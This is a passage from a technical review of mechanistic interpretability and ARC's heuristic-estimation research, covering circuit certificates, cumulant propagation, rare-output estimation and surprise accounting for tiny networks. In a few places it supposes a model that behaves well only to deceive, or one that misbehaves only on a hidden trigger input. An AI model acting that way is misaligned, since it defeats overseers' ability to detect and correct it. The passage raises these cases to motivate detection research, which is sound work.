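*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves that a circuit agrees with the network it came from. It studies small image classifiers, where the pixels can vary continuously, so no sample can include every possible image. The method certifies that the circuit's logits stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's on every image within a small distance of those in a given set. It connects the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then uses an existing verification program to bound the difference between their outputs.

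They compared this method with an otherwise similar search that tests each circuit only on sampled images. All the circuits from the provable method held throughout the surrounding region. The table shows how many of the circuits from the sampling method did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, provable | Time, sampled | Time, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
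| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The provable circuits needed at most about three more components on average than the circuits found by sampling, so sampling had usually left out only a few parts that mattered. Finding the provable circuits took thousands of times longer.

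The researchers can also certify a circuit against different choices of ablation. The circuit's output on the given images must stay within the tolerance for any values of the omitted components that some image in the region could produce. Of the circuits found by setting omitted components to zero or to their averages, only 33% to 63% met this standard. The certificate directly bounds the effect of everything outside the circuit, and it removes much of the dependence on ablation method that Miller and colleagues found. But it applies only to a small region around particular images.

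These guarantees also help with cancelling components. Suppose a network's output is x₂, and a circuit computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. But removing only one changes it, so a search that removes one component at a time would keep both. The researchers proved that if a circuit has to satisfy both kinds of guarantee and the possible replacement values meet certain conditions, adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid. A one-at-a-time search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it invalid, though a smaller circuit made of different components may exist.

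Unlike a compact proof, such a certificate requires no account of what the circuit computes, and understanding the network better does not make the verification program run faster. The method also depends on verification programs that cannot yet handle the largest models.

### Generating proofs from learned features

Gross, Yip and Wu and their colleagues had to design a new proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how researchers could generate one automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of dictionary entries to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The aim is to bound a model's loss on a chosen dataset. The proof works through the network layer by layer, using the inequality

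ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + t_l.

Here ε_l is the upper bound on the difference between the real activations at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input, and t_l is the new error that the layer introduces. If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and can double existing differences, the bound after ten layers is about 102. If K_l is instead 1 at every layer, so that existing differences cannot grow, the bound is 1. Most differences in a real network may grow far less than the maximum, but the proof has to use the maximum at every layer.

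To bound the new error in an MLP layer, the researchers keep only the dictionary entry with the largest effect on each neuron and count the effects of all the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest entry supplied an average of only 30% of a neuron's input, measured in absolute value. The resulting bounds gave some information about individual MLP layers but were too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

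The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on these smaller contributions. This raised the largest entry's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with about 25% more error. They also tested the effect on the model's predictions by keeping only the largest entry at each neuron in one middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of entries recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

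The story model was the same in all these experiments, so part of its apparent tail of small contributions came from the choice of dictionary. However, a stronger penalty halved the performance that the full set of entries could recover in that layer, which moved some of the unexplained computation from the interactions between entries into the reconstruction error.

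## Estimating the combined effect of small terms from the weights

The proofs in the previous section assume that unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way, which rarely comes close to happening in real networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, proposes estimating the combined effect instead of bounding it. Researchers start by assuming that the small terms are unrelated, then revise the estimate if they find reason to think otherwise. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be correct, but it can be less pessimistic than a proven bound.

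### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains that this kind of reasoning is common in number theory. A random whole number below N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. Proving how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely difficult, but treating the two events as independent gives an estimated probability of about 1/(ln N)². Known relationships between the two events then change this estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, assuming independence gives a badly wrong estimate, because one of the two numbers is always even.

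A fair bit is the simplest case in which the presumption fails. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose a network multiplies X by itself. If we assume that the two inputs to the multiplication are independent, the average result is ½ × ½ = ¼. But 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the true average is ½. The exact rule is

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of X with itself is its variance, which is ¼ for a fair bit. An estimate that tracks covariance is therefore ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is correct.

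The first section's estimate for 3,000 small components with independent signs relies on this presumption. So does the estimate that treats the remainders as noise in the attention head Gross and colleagues studied. That estimate came much closer to the true error than their short proofs did.

Estimates of this kind can get worse as researchers learn more. Suppose one group of components raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. An analyst who has noticed neither group estimates a total of 0, which is correct, while one who has found only the first estimates 2. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any estimator to improve with every valid argument. They list six other properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six.

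### Propagating a distribution through a layer

An algorithm can apply the presumption to a network by summarising the input distribution with a few statistics and calculating how each layer changes them, without ever running the network on a particular input.

Mean propagation tracks only averages. The method is exact when a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but it fails at the nonlinear step. For example, suppose the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying the ReLU to the mean gives 0, but the true average output is about 0.40 because only positive inputs contribute to it.

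Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. For a layer that calculates z = Wx and then a = ReLU(z), it has three steps:

1. Calculate the means and covariances of z from those of x. The means are Wμ and the covariances are WΣWᵀ, where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of x. This step is exact.
2. Treat the entries of z as jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, and calculate the average of each ReLU's output.
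3. Calculate the variances and covariances of the outputs under the same assumption, and pass them to the next layer.

This is enough to predict some kinds of cancellation. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each output has a variance of 0.34, so if they were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.68. But only one neuron is active at a time, which gives the outputs a covariance of −0.16 and reduces the variance of their sum to 0.36. If the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the same covariance increases the variance of the difference from 0.68 to 1. Whether the two neurons' variations cancel or reinforce each other depends on both the weights and the covariances.

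Covariances describe only pairs, and some relationships involve three or more quantities. Suppose X and Y are independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z = XY. All three have mean 0, and every pair has covariance 0, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances predicts an average of 0 for XYZ. In fact XYZ is always 1. A third-order cumulant measures what the lower-order statistics miss:

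κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Here it equals 1. Cumulants exist for every order. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a Gaussian distribution, all higher cumulants are zero. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some chosen order K and assumes the rest are zero unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of quantities.

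The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer with 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order entries, 16.8 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order entries, including repetitions. Tracking only the important ones reduces computation but can produce impossible results. Suppose three neurons always have the same activation, with variance 1, so that every covariance is also 1. If the estimator tracks the first neuron's covariances with the other two but omits the covariance between those two, it calculates the variance of "first minus second minus third" as 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, although a variance cannot be negative. Christiano and colleagues described this problem and said that finding an algorithm that avoids it was their research priority.

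### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With N samples, the typical error is the standard deviation of the output divided by √N, however large or complicated the network is. The sample average also reflects every interaction between small terms, even those nobody has described. Suppose the presumption of independence predicts that a circuit outputs 1 on half its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but an estimate from the circuit's structure would have to account for whatever causes the difference to arrive at 49%.

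Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) nevertheless conjectures that an estimator that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, if it has suitable advice. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies which question to answer. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an advice string π, such that for every tolerance ε above 0,

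E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The left side is the estimator's average squared error over random contexts, and the right side is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. The estimator's running time must be at most proportional to the time that sampling would take. For example, when ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of sampling with 10,000 inputs in about the same time.

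The advice describes structure that the estimator could not find in time, such as which correlations to track. It can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's length. Without the context c, the advice could simply state the answer, so the principle requires the same advice to work across randomly chosen contexts. A second version of the principle also requires an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training and produces the advice π in at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

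ARC expects that this advice could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, so the principle drops the requirement that people be able to understand an explanation. It instead sets a precise standard for how much of a network's behaviour an explanation should account for.

The principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, since otherwise it could just take samples, but this requirement has no formal definition. ARC gives an example in which there is a structural reason to expect an average output of 0, but the estimator checks 100 inputs and each gives an output of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which accounts for those 100 inputs without generalizing to the others. A sampling method would return 1. As a rough test, a method is mechanistic if it uses no random or pseudorandom sampling, though ARC acknowledges that this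 is not entirely correct. Researchers can therefore measure an estimator's accuracy and speed objectively, but must use their own judgment to decide whether it is mechanistic.

### Where sampling fails

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare event. With N samples, the typical error in estimating a probability p is about 1/√(pN) of the true value, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about 100 million samples. With far fewer than 1/p samples, the event probably never occurs and the estimate is zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

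ARC gives the example of a detector that classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds with a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But about a million samples for each condition are enough to roughly estimate its probability, and multiplying the three estimates gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

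The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If some mechanism made all three hold on one input in a billion, those 3 million samples would probably not reveal it, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. Justifying the multiplication therefore requires knowing how the network produces the conditions.

An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not be good enough for such events. For an event with probability 10⁻¹² and ε = 0.001, the formula allows a typical error of about 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times the probability. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

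### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways of estimating how often rare outputs occur in transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of inputs, such as random strings of Python tokens or English words, in which each token was independent of the others. For each distribution, they tried to estimate how often the model would give a particular token the highest logit. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true frequencies, then selected 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to get the highest logit even once under ordinary sampling.

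Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs only when the prompt ends in a token that normally appears there once in a million prompts. The method could put that token at the end of half its prompts and give each success a weight of (1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/2), or two in a million. One version adjusted each token position separately. The other repeatedly changed an input one token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens.

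A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recorded the model's final activations on sampled inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then applied the presumption of independence to the two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the fraction of these that gave the target token the highest logit.

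Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat a simple method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. That simple method was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that adjusts each token position separately worked better in the smaller models, while the one that searches for combinations of tokens worked better in the larger models, perhaps because interactions between tokens mattered more there.

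But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the bits as independent fair coin flips gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC wants estimates based on structure for cases like this.

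*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) revised part of the comparison. Wu and Hilton's error score is infinite when an estimate is zero, as many of the original estimates were, so they had adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They introduced a score that stays finite at zero and applied it to the unadjusted estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The two parts that QLD combines are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

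Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and moves the copies within a distribution fitted to the model's activations. The distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve and treats its coordinates as independent, so the method also relies on the presumption of independence. The severe underestimates for some tokens came from poor fits in the tails.

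The best method depended on how the score treated overestimates and underestimates. Wu and Hilton's original score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. QLD did better than the new method on scores that penalize underestimates more, because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, the new method did best in the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with QLD in the two-layer model. The rarest cases are hard to score, since a token with a one-in-a-billion probability would appear only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs used as ground truth.

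These experiments cover single tokens in small models. They also do not test estimation from the weights alone, because QLD and the new method both start by running the model to collect activations.

### Random networks that are easier to estimate than to sample

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses no sampling. The algorithm takes the weights of a network and estimates the network's average output on Gaussian inputs. The networks consist only of ordinary neurons, with n neurons in every layer. Each weight is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as in a network before training.

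It does so by cumulant propagation, starting from the inputs, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are 0. To handle each nonlinear function φ, it approximates φ with a series of polynomials. If higher cumulants are zero, the covariance of two outputs is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) bₖ(i) bₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ,

where k counts up from 1 and the coefficients b depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each input. For ReLU neurons whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the first two terms are c/4 and about 0.08c². The covariance between two different neurons' inputs is typically of order 1/√n. At a width of 256 that is about 1/16, and the second term is only 2% of the first.

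Approximating a neuron's covariance with itself is harder. Here c is 1, the second term is 32% of the first, and the later terms do not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm cannot drop them. It separately tracks the cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, and when K is odd it also tracks one summary number from the next order. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/n^K, whereas in an experiment without these adjustments the error no longer fell as the width increased.

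For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². The best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions when ε² is at most of order 1/n². They expect it to hold for other activation functions, such as ReLU, which they used in their experiments.

In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, reports that in some cases the four-layer estimates matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation.

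To test the method on rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, third-order cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation was better than every alternative the researchers tried down to probabilities of about two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower.

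This is good evidence that researchers can estimate the combined effect of many small terms without listing them or assuming the worst, but the evidence covers only narrow conditions. The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth, and fourth-order propagation did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error of a fourth-order estimate by 16. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks become very deep, or in narrow networks when the required error is very small.

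The comparisons also count arithmetic operations, not running time. In practice the algorithms often take longer than sampling, because a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the time. ARC says it made no serious attempt to optimise the algorithms for real hardware, so this limitation may be temporary, and it is less fundamental than the restriction to random weights.

### Why training breaks the method

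In a wide random network, the input to each neuron is a sum of many terms with unrelated weights, so it is close to Gaussian. The higher cumulants are small, and there is no particular reason to expect them to reinforce one another. Training changes the weights together to reduce a loss, which can create the relationships that the algorithm ignores. If a network learns to compute Z = XY, as in the earlier example, the third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is 1 even though every covariance is 0.

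Many tiny cumulants could together cause as much error as one large one. For example, 256 uncorrelated activations with variance 1 form about 2.8 million groups of three different activations. If each group's cumulant has a size of 0.0001 and the signs are random, the sum of the activations has a skewness, or asymmetry, of only about 0.0002. If the cumulants are all positive, the skewness is about 0.4. By the usual first-order correction for skewness, this makes a sum four standard deviations above the mean about five times as likely as a Gaussian estimate implies. The means and covariances are the same in both cases, and no single cumulant stands out in either.

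Tracking more orders does not always work. ARC points out that with a badly chosen final layer, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, so there may be no safe order at which to stop. The algorithm would need to know which high-order cumulants matter, and there is no known general method for finding them in a trained network. ARC suspects that a second algorithm could provide this information as advice, updated after each training step. ARC compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

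ARC has worked on a simple version of the problem, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. It planned to approximate the network with a high-degree polynomial and supply the coefficients as advice. The estimator would then have to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. By the time of *Competing with sampling*, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

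Another idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The description would capture what training put into the weights, and the estimator could treat the rest as noise. ARC no longer thinks this works quite as first proposed. For example, a model might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The useful structure might then be in the scrambled result rather than in the weights.

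Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

### Whether an explanation always exists

The advice string can help only if the network's behaviour has an explanation to put in it. A circuit whose outputs were random bits would output 1 on all 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. If a circuit does this, it seems reasonable to expect a structural cause. The no-coincidence conjecture is that, more generally, any computation whose behaviour is far too unlikely to be chance has some structural explanation. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed wide neural networks as a baseline for studying a computational version of the conjecture.

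Checking all 1,024 inputs would prove the claim about the circuit, but Christiano and colleagues consider this a bad explanation because it replaces one surprising fact with 1,024 surprising steps. They suggest a good explanation should make the behaviour unsurprising without itself being as long and surprising. ARC later developed this idea into surprise accounting.

Christiano and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from mathematics. In 1853, for example, Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave 1, and mathematicians eventually found a heuristic reason. The researchers also sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. The estimate is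 also weak evidence about trained networks, because mathematicians favour questions with enough structure to study, and an explanation of a large network could be far longer than anything they have examined.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

Even if the advice exists, training might not reveal it. Matolcsi (2025) became very sceptical of the programme after working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. One obstacle described in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that some facts a model learns have no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" in text, and a model of language has to take this as given. An explanation that treats such facts as axioms could also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as an axiom, and so fail to detect a model that behaves well only to deceive. Matolcsi doubts that there is a clear line between facts that can be treated as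 axioms and facts that need an explanation.

ARC planned at the time to give an explanation a limited budget and reward it for covering what mattered most, rather than draw a line between what to explain and what to leave out. Matolcsi thought that explaining anything interesting required deciding how to spend that budget, and that nobody knew how to do this. A defender of the plan replied that such choices are already settled in ordinary training, where a model memorises facts about Obama but learns general rules for falling fruit. A critic answered that in training those choices are settled by what improves the model's predictions, whereas an explanation would have to cover deception even when this did not help to predict the model's performance, while still leaving out countless other details that did not help either.

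In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a different reply to these objections. ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as unexplainable. For example, its estimators should predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and predict this more accurately from the program's mechanism than by playing out games. The advice describes the structure the network learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation on each question. On this view, researchers do not need to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. Facts such as "Obama" following "Barack" belong in a separate description of the training data, which should use the simplest facts that account for the model's performance.

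This makes the programme more precise and easier to test, but also more ambitious, as the reply acknowledges. It does not provide a way to find the advice. Someone must still choose which facts to include, although these are now facts about the data instead of the network. The reply also describes this part of the plan as less developed than the rest.

Separating the network from its data may be difficult in practice. One proposal is to define the inputs with a second AI model that generates realistic text from random numbers, which would turn the question into a pure computation. According to the same discussion, however, the second model also learned from real data, so researchers would have to explain its behaviour too. Another ARC researcher conceded that realistic applications to alignment cannot avoid the question of unexplained regularities in data, and agreed to give it some attention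 alongside the work on formal explanations.

That researcher also considered it one of the most serious objections that very small probabilities may be lost in the noise of the estimate. For instance, a model could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can factorise. ARC uses this example to argue that its methods must work even for inputs that no one can generate. On any ordinary distribution of inputs, the correct factors would be far less likely to appear than the events in the experiments on random networks, where the estimates lost their advantage at a probability of about two in 100 million.

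## Attempts to explain very small trained networks completely

ARC's best estimates so far are for wide networks with random weights. In January 2026 it also released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, to see how completely anyone could explain them. The collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers studied closely has 432, and they could not fully explain it.

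### Counting surprise in bits

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights. (Strictly, the estimate should be of the loss, but the two are closely related.) One way to judge the estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. This comparison underlies the matching sampling principle. The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to define full understanding.

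Surprise accounting measures everything in bits. A fact that had probability p of being true by chance carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone either way therefore costs 1 bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2¹¹ costs about 11. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

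The first term counts the facts in the explanation that hold for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves that feed a final gate, and it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

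| What the explanation has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise from 1 bit per input to log₂(4/3), or 0.415. The pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the total by itself, because it adds 15 bits and removes about as many. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the output, "A or not A", is always TRUE. The author had built the circuit by negating a random half, so there was no further structure to find.

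For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the number of bits of optimisation that selected it. If training picks out one in 2ᵏ possible settings of the weights, it has done k bits of optimisation. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is as low as k, and a higher total suggests that the network has structure nobody has described. At most, k is the number of bits needed to store the weights.

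This standard allows long explanations. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total. By the same reasoning, a list of thousands of heuristics could be a complete explanation if training selected that many separate rules.

### The network with ten parameters

The three networks that ARC describes in detail all find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons, the hidden state, after each. The hidden state h starts at zero, and the network calculates

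h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

logits = W_oh h_n,

where x_t is the next number and n is the length of the sequence. The position with the highest logit is the answer. ARC tests the networks on numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The smallest network has two neurons and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is just to find the smaller one. It makes an error on about one in 13,000 inputs. To see why, we can first rescale the neurons so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which does not change the network's output. The first row of W_hh is then (−p, q) and the second is (r, −s). In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1.

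Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first number, neuron 1 holds x₀ and neuron 2 holds 0. After the second number,

neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀)

neuron 2 = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁).

Let Δ be the logit of the second position minus the logit of the first. The signs of the output weights make Δ equal to B times neuron 2 minus A times neuron 1, where A and B are positive. There are three cases:

- **x₁ is above r x₀.** Only neuron 1 is active, so Δ is negative and the network correctly chooses x₀ as the smaller number.
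- **x₁ is below p x₀.** Only neuron 2 is active, so Δ is positive and the network correctly chooses x₁.
- **x₁ is between p x₀ and r x₀.** Both neurons are active, and Δ = (Br + Ap) x₀ − (A + B) x₁.

When x₀ is negative, there are three similar regions, with q and s in place of p and r. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two of the six regions where both neurons are active. It makes none there if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal, because Δ then changes sign exactly where the two numbers are equal.

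Neither neuron has to compare the numbers correctly for this to happen. If A and B are both 1, p is 0.8 and r is 1.2, then neurons 1 and 2 are each too large by 0.2x₀. The errors cancel, and Δ is 2x₀ − 2x₁. An explanation of the network's accuracy has to include this cancellation, which does not appear when either neuron is considered alone.

In the trained network, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). As a result, on a graph of x₁ against x₀, the line where the answer changes is tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian from its correct position. The errors in the two regions together span 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle, 2π. This gives one error in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would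 need tens of thousands of runs to achieve similar precision, while this calculation takes a handful of operations.

ARC counts 40 bits of surprise in total. It assigns 14 bits to the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1, 4 bits to which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron, and 11 bits to each of the two near-equalities. The calculation is almost exact, so no significant surprise remains. The 4 bits for the coefficients seem unnecessary, because the ratio of the coefficients in those four regions is p, q, r or s, which were already compared with 1. A stricter count would be about 36 bits.

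ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so its claim of full understanding rests partly on judgment. The analysis also shows that the network would always be right if p, q, r and s were 1 and every output weight were 1 or −1, with the same signs as before.

### Approximate symmetries in 32 parameters

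The second network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could still have examined its regions one by one, but did not consider that an adequate explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in larger networks checking them would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

ARC instead used approximate symmetries, which allow one calculation to cover several cases. The perfect ten-parameter network has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons' values, so the three regions with negative x₀ mirror the three with positive x₀, and an analyst needs to check only three of the six. In a trained network, the mirror images usually differ slightly. The analyst must then decide how much computation to use on the differences, and the symmetry reduces the total surprise only if confirming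 it takes fewer bits than the checks it replaces.

The researchers produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and require different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, which was 99.99% accurate.

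### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its neurons can be on or off in 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns over ten steps. Only some of these can occur, but that is still far too many to check, so the researchers instead looked for neurons whose values had a recognisable meaning.

They began with neurons 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, the weights between these two are close to 1 or −1. If x is the latest number, and the right-hand sides use the values from the previous step, the two neurons approximately follow the rules

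N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4).

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. If the sum is m before the network reads x, neuron 2 becomes m and neuron 4 becomes x − m, or 0 if x is smaller than m. The new sum is therefore the larger of m and x.

Three more neurons build on this pair:

N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x).

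Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, because neuron 2 is one step behind. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. The table shows what these rules give for the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.1.

| Latest number | N2 | N4 | N7 | N6 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
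| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

In the last row, neurons 6 and 7 have the same value because leaving out 0.3 does not change the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out 1.2, which lowers the maximum to 0.5, so its value is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This is useful for the task because the maximum without the largest number is the second largest.

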